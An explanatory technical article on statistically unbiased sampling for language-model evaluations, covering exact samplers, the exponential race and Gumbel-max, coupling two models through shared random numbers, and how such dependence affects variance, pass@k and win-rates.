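# Unbiased sampling schemes for evaluating language models

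## What must a sampling scheme preserve for a measured rate to stay correct?

An evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something, such as solving a task, refusing a request or misbehaving. Language models produce text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both correct and wrong answers. Evaluators therefore sample multiple responses and count how many show the behavior. In the default scheme, independent sampling, each response uses fresh random numbers, so knowing one response doesn't help predict the next. Other schemes make the responses depend on one another without changing the distribution of any single response. Some of these schemes give the same answer as independent sampling with much less computation, but they also distort certain commonly reported scores. A little probability theory is enough to tell which scores they distort.

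### How a model produces a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model generates them one at a time. A neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A sampler draws one token from this distribution, and the program appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

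In theory, all the randomness in this process comes from the sampler. *Heads or Tails* (2025), which treats a language model as a causal system, accordingly defines one as a next-token distribution paired with a function that takes the distribution and a random number r between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Suppose the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1 and "No" 0.9. The function could return "Yes" when r is below 0.1 and "No" otherwise. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, "Yes" comes up 10% of the time. Other functions also return tokens with the correct probabilities. The exponential race, for example, draws a random exponential number for each token, divides it by the token's probability, and picks the token with the smallest result.

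Decoding settings change the network's next-token probabilities before the sampler draws from them. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Truncation discards unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For Qwen3 models, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) uses the recommended temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20.

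An evaluation tests a *policy*, which is a model together with its decoding settings (temperature, truncation, stopping rule). Both determine the distribution of responses to a prompt, so changing the settings changes how often each whole response occurs. Evaluators already account for this. For example, the safety benchmark in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) holds temperature and top-p constant across conditions for each model, so that a difference in safety cannot come from a difference in decoding.

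### The rate and the error in it

A *measured rate* is an estimate of the probability that a response drawn from the policy has a given property. That probability is an expectation. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces response y, and let h(y) be 1 if y has the property and 0 if it does not. The true rate is then

p = Σ π(y) h(y),

with the sum running over all possible responses. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many responses. The evaluator draws n of them and reports the average of h.

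A measured rate can be wrong because of bias or variance. *Bias* is the difference between the true rate and the estimate's average over endless repetitions of the whole evaluation. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the estimate from that long-run average, and the *standard error* is its square root, which is on the same scale as the rate. For yes/no scores from independent responses, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of responses and the observed average is used for p. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of responses and 100 are drawn independently, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 4% to about 16%. Drawing 400 responses would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. Drawing more responses does not reduce bias, so if the sampling scheme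 produces the behaviour 12% of the time, the error bars will narrow around 12% instead of the true 10%.

A single response is a poor estimate of a rate. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures with five seeds each (a seed is the number from which a pseudorandom generator produces all the noise for a response). One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers in its 20 runs. Those runs mix four temperatures, and therefore four policies, but single responses are also unreliable at a fixed temperature. At temperature 1.0, one response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time.

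Evaluations with many questions have a second source of noise, the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Data noise counts only if the evaluator wants to know the second.

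A sampling scheme can reduce only prediction noise, but there is a lot of it. In one of Miller's examples, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model answers each question once. Prediction noise then makes up two thirds of the total variance. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, the prediction noise in the difference between their scores typically exceeds the data noise.

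### One response alone, two responses together

The *marginal distribution* of a response is its distribution considered alone. The *joint distribution* of several responses also describes how they depend on one another. Many joint distributions can have the same marginals.

In the yes/no example, a random number r determines the first response, which is "Yes" when r is below 0.1. The second response could use a fresh random number, r again, or 1 − r. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the pair r and 1 − r: if r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so is 1 − r.

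| Random number for the second response | Both "Yes" | Only the first "Yes" | Only the second "Yes" | Neither | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh number (independent) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 21 points |
| r again (identical) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 30 points |
| 1 − r (opposed) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 20 points |

In every row, the first response is "Yes" with probability 0.10 (the sum of the first two probability columns), and so is the second (the sum of the first and third). An observer who saw only one of the two responses could not tell which scheme produced it.

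An *exact sampler* is a sampling scheme in which each response, taken alone, follows the policy's distribution, however the responses depend on one another. The schemes in all three rows are exact samplers.

### Why the average stays correct

Let q(a, b) be the joint probability that the first response is a and the second is b. The expected value of the average score is

Σₐ Σ_b q(a, b) × [h(a) + h(b)]/2.

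This splits into two sums, one for each response. In the first, h(a) does not depend on b, so summing q(a, b) over all b gives the marginal probability of a, which is π(a) for an exact sampler. The first sum is therefore ½ Σ π(a) h(a), or p/2. The second sum is also p/2 by the same argument, so the total is p and the estimate is unbiased.

The argument does not require the two responses to be independent, which would mean q(a, b) = π(a) × π(b). It uses the linearity of expectation, by which the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are dependent. Li and colleagues state the result for any number of responses and any quantity computed from one response at a time, so it covers response length or a grade out of ten as well as yes/no properties. As Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, it also covers the difference between two models' average scores, since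 that is one average minus another.

The number of responses has to be fixed in advance. Suppose a model answers "Yes" 10% of the time, and an evaluator draws one response, stops if it is "Yes", and otherwise draws a second. Every draw is exact and independent, but the reported average is 1 with probability 0.10, ½ with probability 0.09, and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 14.5% instead of 10%.

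Many methods for getting varied responses are not exact samplers, so the proof fails for them at the step that replaces the marginal with π. Li and colleagues point out that beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial texts at each step, does not sample from the model's distribution. A randomised version draws sets of distinct responses, but forbidding repeats changes the probabilities. The evaluator then has to correct with importance weights, each the ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the policy it came from, and these weights tend to have high variance. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, ask the model for several candidates in one pass, or show it the earlier candidates before it writes the next. They report more diversity at comparable quality, but a response written with other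 candidates in its context answers a different prompt from the one under test, and there is no reason to expect the same rate.

A product feature can also bias a measured rate. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that first checks whether the model's greedy response (the most probable token at every step) begins as a refusal. If so, it returns that refusal, and otherwise it samples at high temperature. If a model's greedy response to a prompt is a refusal, but only 70% of its high-temperature responses are, the model now refuses every time. This may well be good for users, but it creates a new policy whose refusal rate does not estimate the old one's. The same paper mentions speculative decoding, which uses a second, "draft" model but still provably samples from the target model's distribution, so measured rates stay correct.

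### What dependence does change

The proof covers the expected value of an average and nothing more. The variance depends on the joint distribution, as the last column of the table already shows. For k responses with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of the measured rate is

p(1 − p)/k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

In the earlier example of 100 responses and a behaviour with a 10% rate, the standard error is 3 points when ρ = 0. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 7.3 points, and 100 identical responses raise it to 30. The estimate from identical responses is still unbiased but almost worthless, because the measured rate is 0% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise.

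Worse, the usual error bar does not reveal the problem. If the observed average is 0% or 100%, the formula for independent responses gives a standard error of zero. Miller documents a milder case in real data, where the dependence comes from the questions. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping raises one standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. When the correlation is negative, the usual error bar is too wide instead.

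Dependence between responses can change the expected value of a score computed from several responses together. The chance that at least one of the two responses in the table is "Yes" is 0.19 if they are independent, 0.10 if they are identical and 0.20 if they are opposed. (If "Yes" counts as success, this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses succeeds, for k = 2.) The chance that the two disagree is 0.18, 0 or 0.20, respectively. Larsen's headline figure, the share of prompts whose label changes between runs, is also this type of score, so a dependent scheme could change it even if the model stays the same. The same problem affects majority votes and win-rates, which record how often a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that sharing random numbers between models can change win-rates, and even the ranking of three or more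 models, however many responses are drawn.

### Why anyone would want it

Evaluators sample mostly to save money. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to weigh the number of test items and trials against their budget. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. If the target is an average, an exact sampler can reduce the cost without changing what the evaluation estimates.

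Comparisons between models perhaps benefit most from a change in sampling scheme. Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagine an evaluator who compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. Under independent sampling, the copies will differ on some prompts by luck, and the evaluator may need many responses to conclude that neither is better. If both copies use the same random numbers, they agree on every prompt from the start. For models that are similar but not identical, sharing random numbers reduces the variance of the difference in scores by twice the covariance of the two scores, if that covariance is positive. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three benchmarks, the method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The saving shrinks as the models' scores become less correlated.

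Making one model's responses depend on each other can also reduce redundancy among them, since independent draws often repeat the same likely answers. Li and colleagues spread the random numbers out evenly and matched the pass@k of independent sampling with 25–47% fewer responses on four sets of puzzles. Their method deliberately changes pass@k, which is a joint score over several responses. The models had 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and wrote at most 280 tokens, so the figures may not carry over to long chains of reasoning, which the paper leaves to future work.

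The last attraction is that anyone who keeps the seeds can regenerate an alarming response later and examine it. This is possible because the evaluator has to control the sampler's random numbers to make responses depend on one another in a chosen way, and the model, prompt and random numbers together determine the response. On real hardware the replay may not be perfect. Larsen found that 5–12% of prompts changed label between runs even at temperature 0, where sampling involves no randomness, and he attributes this partly to floating-point arithmetic on the graphics processors and partly to inconsistency in the labelling model.

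## How does an exponential race draw an exact sample?

A sampler has to use random numbers to pick each token with exactly the probability that the network computed for it. The exponential race does this by giving every token in the vocabulary a random arrival time, which tends to be earlier for likelier tokens, and returning the token that arrives first. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library behind many language models, implements an equivalent procedure called Gumbel-max. Many evaluators therefore already use the method without having chosen it. Some watermarks for generated text also use the race, with a secret key supplying the random numbers.

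### Why each token wins with the right probability

Let pᵢ be the next-token probability of token i. The race independently draws a random number Eᵢ for each token from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and the token with the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ wins. This notation follows *Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2025).

An exponential random number with mean 1 is always positive and exceeds any value t ≥ 0 with probability e^(−t). Software can generate one by drawing a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log U.

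Suppose three tokens have probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the software draws E = (0.9, 0.3, 0.5). The arrival times are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, 0.3/0.3 = 1.0 and 0.5/0.1 = 5.0. Token 2 has the earliest arrival time, so it wins the race, even though token 1 has twice its probability.

To see that token i wins with probability pᵢ, call its arrival time Tᵢ = Eᵢ/pᵢ. This time is later than t exactly when Eᵢ is greater than pᵢt, which has probability e^(−pᵢt). The probability density of Tᵢ at t is therefore pᵢe^(−pᵢt). Token i wins at time t if it arrives at t and every other token arrives later. The exponential numbers are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

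pᵢe^(−pᵢt) × ∏_{j≠i} e^(−pⱼt) = pᵢe^(−t).

The exponents add up to −t because the token probabilities add up to one. Integrating e^(−t) over all possible winning times, from zero to infinity, gives 1, so token i wins with probability pᵢ. The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers only approximate.

The product on the right also separates into a factor that depends only on the token and one that depends only on the time, so the winning time is independent of which token wins. This independence is useful for reconstructing noise that an evaluator didn't save.

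### The same race in logarithms

Papers on language models usually describe the race in its logarithmic form, Gumbel-max. Taking the negative logarithm of an arrival time gives

−log(Eᵢ/pᵢ) = log pᵢ + Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = −log Eᵢ.

The negative logarithm reverses the order, so the token with the smallest arrival time has the largest value of log pᵢ + Gᵢ. The noise Gᵢ is at most x when Eᵢ is at least e^(−x), which has probability exp(−e^(−x)), so Gᵢ has a standard Gumbel distribution. In the example, the three sums are −0.41, 0 and −1.61, the negative logarithms of the arrival times 1.5, 1.0 and 5.0, and token 2 wins again.

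The logarithmic form suits language models because a network's raw outputs, its logits, are log-probabilities plus an unknown constant. Adding the same constant to every token's score doesn't change which score is largest, so the sampler can use the logits directly. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with inverse transform sampling (or inverse-CDF sampling), which lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws one uniform random number, and returns the token whose segment contains it. The earlier rule that returned "Yes" when r was below 0.1 is an example. This method needs normalised probabilities but only one random number per token generated, whereas the race needs one for every entry in the vocabulary.

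### From one token to a whole response

A policy's probability π(y) for a whole response y is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on up to the end marker. To sample a response, the software runs a new race for each token with fresh exponential numbers. The earlier numbers determine the text so far, but the new ones are independent of them, so the proof for a single token still applies, and the next token has the correct probability given that text. Multiplying these conditional probabilities shows that the software samples y with probability exactly π(y).

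The noise must be fresh at every step. Suppose a model gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each at the first step, and again at the second step whatever came first. With fresh noise, the software writes AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each. If it reuses the first step's noise at the second, it writes AA half of the time and BB the other half, even though each token, considered separately, still has the right probability.

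Noise drawn fresh at each step can still be reproduced later. To generate altered versions of student writing, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise at each step, changes the model's input, and reruns Gumbel-max with the recorded values. For a response of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, this means holding 100 million values in memory. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) instead store the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise when they need it. The stored states also keep the noise aligned with positions in the text. If an evaluator restarts a response from its fortieth token using only the original seed, the fortieth step gets the noise that belonged to the first.

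### Sharing the random numbers between two models

The exponential numbers don't depend on the probabilities, so two models with the same vocabulary can use the same ones. Suppose the second model's probabilities are q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With E = (0.9, 0.3, 0.5), its arrival times are 1.8, 1.0 and 2.5, so it picks token 2, as the first model did.

With E = (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), the models draw different tokens. The first model's arrival times are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.0, so it draws token 1. The second model's are 1.8, 2.0 and 1.0, so it draws token 3. Each race is still valid on its own, so each model's token has exactly the right distribution. Sharing the noise is a coupling, so it changes only how the two draws depend on each other.

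Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, work out how often the two models agree. Both pick token i if Eᵢ/pᵢ is smaller than Eⱼ/pⱼ, and Eᵢ/qᵢ is smaller than Eⱼ/qⱼ, for every other token j. Rearranged, these conditions require

Eⱼ > Eᵢ × max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ) for every j other than i.

If Eᵢ has the value t, each condition holds with probability exp(−t × max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)). Multiplying these together with the density of Eᵢ, which is e^(−t), and integrating over t gives the probability that both models pick token i. Adding up over the tokens gives the match probability:

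P(match) = Σᵢ 1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ).

The inner sum includes j = i, which contributes 1, and the outer sum leaves out any token to which either model gives zero probability. For the two models in the example, the calculation is:

| Token i | Inner sum | Probability that both models pick i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 + 1 + 0.667 = 3.667 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 0.100 |

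The models agree with probability 0.873. With independent noise, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.41. The extra agreement can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models.

### How much agreement is possible

Two models with different probabilities can't always agree. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

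TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. In the example, it is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

The probability that both models pick token i is at most min(pᵢ, qᵢ), because one picks it with probability pᵢ and the other with probability qᵢ. These minimums add up to 1 − TV, so no coupling can make the models agree more often than that. In the example, the limit is 0.90, and the race comes within three percentage points of it.

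A *maximal coupling* reaches the limit. Daliri and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which ordinary speculative decoding also uses. The first model draws a token *a* from p. The second model keeps *a* with probability min(1, qₐ/pₐ). If it rejects *a*, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under q than under p, with probability proportional to the difference.

In the example, the second model always keeps token 2 or 3, and keeps token 1 with probability 5/6. When it rejects token 1, it switches to token 3, the only token whose probability is higher under q. It therefore returns token 1 with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, token 2 with probability 0.3, and token 3 with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.2, which matches q exactly. The two models return different tokens only when the second rejects token 1, which happens with probability 0.1.

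With a maximal coupling, the second model's sampler needs the first model's token and probabilities. In a race, each sampler needs only the shared noise, so an evaluator can run models months apart and add a new one without rerunning the others. A maximal coupling also makes the second model's output depend on which model it is paired with. Daliri and colleagues asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently. Under standard speculative decoding, it gave three different answers depending on whether it ran alone, with a 9-billion-parameter draft model or with a 2-billion-parameter one. When both models in each pair drew their tokens with a shared race, the answer was the same with either draft model.

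### What the race guarantees

The race gives up some agreement in exchange for this independence, but Daliri and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Take a token i that p makes no more likely than q does. Multiplying the top and bottom of its term in the match formula by pᵢ gives

pᵢ / Σⱼ max(pⱼ, qⱼ × pᵢ/qᵢ).

Since pᵢ/qᵢ is at most 1, the denominator is at most Σⱼ max(pⱼ, qⱼ), which equals 1 + TV. The same argument works with p and q swapped. Both models therefore pick token i with probability at least min(pᵢ, qᵢ)/(1 + TV), and adding up over the tokens gives

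P(match) ≥ (1 − TV)/(1 + TV).

In the example, this guarantees an agreement probability of at least 0.9/1.1 = 0.818, and the actual probability is 0.873. In general, the probability of disagreement is at most 2TV/(1 + TV), so the race never disagrees more than twice as often as the best possible coupling. Kobus and Gündüz prove a different lower bound on agreement, Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ), but it never exceeds one half, so the bound based on TV is much more informative for similar models.

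No other method that relies only on shared noise can improve on this guarantee for every pair of distributions. Daliri and colleagues credit the result to Bavarian and colleagues and give a short proof. Consider three models with probabilities (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Each pair has a total variation distance (TV) of ½, so a maximal coupling of any one pair would agree half the time. But each token is impossible for one of the models, so all three can never pick the same token, and at most one pair can agree on any draw. The three match probabilities therefore add to at most 1, and at least one pair agrees no more than a third of the time. This bound equals the guarantee for TV = ½, which is (1 − ½)/(1 + ½) = ⅓.

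The race can do better than this worst case. When only two tokens are possible, it always reaches the maximum of 1 − TV. It also reaches the maximum for (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), where it agrees two thirds of the time. Weighted MinHash, an older method with the same worst-case guarantee, agrees only 7/12 of the time on that pair. Daliri and colleagues prove that the race never agrees less often than Weighted MinHash, though the two can tie, as they do at 0.873 in the running example.

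Daliri and colleagues also tested real next-token distributions. For each of three questions, they took 32 positions in a response and compared the distributions of the Gemma models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, drawing 20,000 pairs of tokens at each position. The paired tokens matched more often with the race than with Weighted MinHash, and the race's match rate was often close to the maximum. Three questions are a small sample. The researchers leave open why the race does so well in practice, but suggest that it may suit distributions like those of language models, in which probability falls off quickly after the first few tokens.

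### What happens when the probabilities change slightly

The race also restricts which disagreements can occur, a property that Oberst and Sontag (2019) call *counterfactual stability* in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Suppose the race picks token i under p, and is then run again with the same noise under q. It can switch to token j only if j's probability has increased relative to i's, meaning that qⱼ/pⱼ > qᵢ/pᵢ.

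If the race uses the same noise under p and q, the winner can change from token i to token j only if qⱼ/qᵢ is greater than pⱼ/pᵢ or, equivalently, qⱼ/pⱼ is greater than qᵢ/pᵢ. Token i beats j under p when Eⱼ/Eᵢ is greater than pⱼ/pᵢ, and j beats i under q when Eⱼ/Eᵢ is less than qⱼ/qᵢ. Since Eⱼ/Eᵢ is the same in both races, both can be true only if qⱼ/qᵢ is greater than pⱼ/pᵢ.

In the running example, token 3 doubles in probability from p to q, token 2 stays the same and token 1 falls. If the first model picks token 3, the second always does too. If the first picks token 2, the second may switch to token 3 but never to token 1.

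Inverse-CDF sampling with a shared uniform number lacks this property, because its result depends on the order of the tokens on the line. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes whose probabilities change from (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) to (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5). If the sampler first returned outcome 2, the uniform number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, that segment belongs to outcome 3, so the sampler always switches from 2 to 3, even though outcome 3 has become less likely and outcome 2 has not. If outcomes 3 and 4 trade places on the line, it always switches to 4. The race can't switch from 2 to 3 under any ordering. By the match formula, it stays with outcome 2 about 77% of the time and otherwise moves to outcome 4, whose probability has more than doubled.

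The order of the tokens also affects how often two models agree. In the running example, models that share a uniform number agree with probability 0.80 if the tokens are in the order 1, 2, 3, and 0.90 if the order is 2, 1, 3. Some orders can therefore produce more agreement than the exponential race, but choosing one reliably requires knowing both distributions.

With a large vocabulary, a bad token order can make two similar models draw different tokens every time. Suppose one model gives tokens 1 to 100 a probability of 1% each, and another does the same for tokens 2 to 101. The total variation distance between them is only 0.01. But if the tokens are in numerical order, every segment shifts by one place, so a shared uniform number never gives the two models the same token. The race gives them the same token with probability 99/101, or about 98%.

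Stability is a convenient property for a sampler, but no one can check it from data. Oberst and Sontag studied what would have happened to patients with sepsis under a different treatment. Many mechanisms fit the same observed frequencies but imply different outcomes for those patients, so choosing the race there is an assumption about the world. Haugh and Singal, as reported by Chatzi and colleagues, argue that stability needs a justification specific to each application and sometimes permits outcomes it was meant to exclude. These objections matter less in an evaluation, because the evaluator chooses the sampler and so knows the mechanism. Each model's measured rate is correct whether or not the sampler is stable.

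### How long two responses stay together

Two models that usually choose the same token can still write different responses. If they match with probability 0.98 at each step, they write the same first 100 tokens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. After the first mismatch, the models continue different texts, and their next-token distributions may have little in common. The two texts can still receive the same score.

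Chatzi and colleagues tested how similar a model's answer stays when one token is changed. They generated answers to 2,000 questions with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, replaced one random token in each answer, and had the model rewrite everything after it. They did this twice per answer, once in the first half and once in the second. The rewritten text was closer to the original when the model reused the original noise than when it drew fresh noise. They repeated the test on Llama 3 8B with inverse-CDF sampling. Reusing the noise again kept the text closer to the original, but not as close as with the race, as the race's stability would suggest.

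In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, whose name was then changed to Maeve in the opening sentence. When the model continued from the edited sentence with fresh noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence came out exactly as before, but the story later diverged and ended differently. Even an edit with no obvious bearing on the plot can change the next-token probabilities enough to change the outcome of a later race.

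### When nobody kept the noise

An evaluator may have an old model's responses but not the random numbers used to sample them. Oberst and Sontag describe how to draw noise that is consistent with an observed result. They work with Gumbel noise, but the procedure is simpler for exponentials. Suppose the old model picked token i from the distribution p. Since the winning time is independent of the winner, the evaluator can draw a winning time W from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and set Eᵢ = pᵢW. Every other token must have arrived later than W, so the evaluator draws an independent Fⱼ from the same exponential distribution for each one and sets Eⱼ = pⱼW + Fⱼ. The evaluator can then use these values in a new model's race. The procedure requires the old model's probabilities at every step, which the evaluator can recompute by running the old model over its own text.

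If the old responses were random draws from the old policy, the reconstructed noise has the same distribution as fresh noise, and the new model's responses are exact samples. This fails if the evaluator selects responses by their content. Suppose someone picks ten alarming responses and reruns their noise on a new model. The results can show whether the new model would have avoided those responses, but they don't estimate how often it produces alarming ones. Saving the original noise wouldn't help, because choosing responses by their content also selects the noise.

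## Can two models be compared on the same random numbers?

Evaluators often want to know how much two models differ, for example how much more often a new version refuses requests than the old one. The exponential race lets them run both models on a prompt with the same random numbers, a technique simulation researchers call *common random numbers*. Each model's responses are still exact samples, so the estimated difference in average scores remains unbiased. Evaluators also usually need fewer responses to estimate it, because less of the measured difference comes from chance.

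In practice, both models get the same seed for a given prompt and repetition. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that this adds no computing time or memory. Each prompt still needs its own seed, because reusing a seed across prompts makes the errors on those prompts correlated.

### How much error the shared numbers remove

Let A be the first model's score on a prompt and B the second's, and write a and b for their distances from their own averages. The squared distance of A − B from its average is (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over the random numbers gives

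Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive if the two models tend to do well on the same draws. If each model gets fresh noise, the covariance is zero on any given prompt. Sharing the noise doesn't change either model's own distribution, so Var(A) and Var(B) stay the same. The variance of the difference therefore falls by exactly twice the covariance, or rises if the covariance is negative.

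Suppose two versions of a model answer a harmful request with a single token, which is either a refusal or not. The old version refuses 90% of the time and the new one 92%. With independent noise, the difference between a pair of responses has variance 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.1636. If both versions use the same noise in a race between the two tokens, the new version refuses whenever the old one does. Both then refuse 90% of the time, only the new version refuses 2% of the time, and neither refuses 8% of the time. The covariance is 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.072, and the variance falls by twice that, to 0.0196. A standard error of one percentage point therefore requires 1,636 pairs of responses with independent noise but only 196 with shared noise.

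For answers this short, an evaluator could skip sampling and read the two probabilities from the networks, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note. Sampling becomes necessary when responses are so long that the evaluator can't add up the probabilities of all the correct ones.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also state the identity for prompts drawn at random, but there it overstates the reduction in variance. Suppose two models always solve the same half of the questions and never solve the rest. Their scores have a covariance of 0.25 across the benchmark, yet sharing random numbers doesn't reduce the variance, because neither model's score on a given question ever changes. The covariance arises because both models solve the same questions, and independent sampling already benefits from this when both models are given the same questions. The correct reduction is twice the covariance within a prompt,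 averaged over prompts.

### Why short answers gain more than long ones

If every answer is a single token, using a shared race for two models can't increase the variance of the estimated difference between their scores. Lowering a token's exponential number never lowers either model's score if the token is correct, and never raises it if the token is wrong. Because both scores respond in the same direction to each of these independent numbers, the Harris inequality implies that their covariance is never negative. This holds even for very different models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the variance falls if there are only two possible answers or if the models are sufficiently similar.

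This protection doesn't extend to longer responses, because the same token can be right in one text and wrong in another. Suppose one model begins "7 is" and the other "7 isn't", and each then picks "prime" or "composite" with equal probability. With shared noise they pick the same word, so exactly one of them is correct. The difference between their scores then has a variance of 1, compared with 0.5 for independent noise.

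More often, the shared numbers stop mattering once the texts differ. A rough approximation is that identical responses get the same score and responses that differ anywhere get independent scores. If both models are correct half the time, sharing then removes a fraction of the variance equal to the probability that the whole responses match. For the earlier pair of models, which match with probability 0.98 at each step, that is 82% for 10 tokens, 13% for 100 and practically nothing for 1,000. The reduction can be larger with real models, since two responses can differ in wording and still reach the same answer.

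Agents, which act through tools over many steps, are likely to diverge faster. If the two models run different commands, they get different results and base their next decisions on different information. The evaluator can also use the same random numbers for both models' environments, for example to set a task's starting files or a simulated user's behaviour. But once one agent takes an extra step, the fifth random event in its run may no longer correspond to the fifth in the other's.

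### What sharing saved in experiments

Corvelo Benz and colleagues (AISTATS, May 2026) compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the college computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The models answered with a single letter. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, with a new seed each time. The researchers treated the difference between the models over 1,000 samples as the true difference and measured how far estimates from smaller subsets were from it. Reducing the error to about 3.4 percentage points took 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with independent noise.

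For more similar Llama models, the saving reached 75%. By the variance identity, if the two scores have equal variance, the fraction of samples saved equals the correlation between them, so a 75% saving requires a correlation of about 0.75.

Sharing random numbers saved much less for most pairs of models. Among the 28 pairs of eight Qwen models, it saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs on MMLU. The figure was about 61% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems answered with a single number, and about 32% on HumanEval, where the models write whole programs. Savings of this size were least common on HumanEval, which has the longest responses, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways. When two models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated, and sharing random numbers worked about as well as using independent ones.

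The method therefore suits comparisons between successive versions of one model, such as before and after fine-tuning or quantisation (storing its weights with fewer bits). The true difference between such versions is also likely to be small and hard to detect.

The models also need the same vocabulary, because the race attaches each random number to a particular token. Small differences are easy to handle. One Mistral version has 768 control tokens that earlier versions lack, so Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave those tokens zero probability in the earlier versions. Models from different families usually divide text into different tokens. An evaluator could convert them to models that generate one character at a time, but current conversion methods use approximations that might change which model performs better.

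The method also requires access to next-token probabilities, so for a closed model, it might be that only the developer and evaluators with whom the developer shares these probabilities can use it.

### Why win-rates change

A win-rate depends on the joint distribution of two responses, because the judge compares them. Suppose a judge prefers refusals in the earlier example and declares a tie if both versions do the same thing. With independent noise, the new version wins 0.92 × 0.10 = 9.2% of the time and the old one wins 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%. With shared noise, the new version wins 2% of the time and the old one never wins. Sharing the noise changes both win-rates but keeps the gap between them at two points.

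With three models, the ranking can change too. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with one preferred and one inferior answer. A model's average win-rate is its chance of beating an opponent, averaged over the two opponents and the two prompts.

| Model | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Average success | Win-rate, independent | Win-rate, shared | Wins minus losses, both schemes |
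|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 | +0.0075 |
| m2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 | −0.0075 |
| m3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 | 0 |

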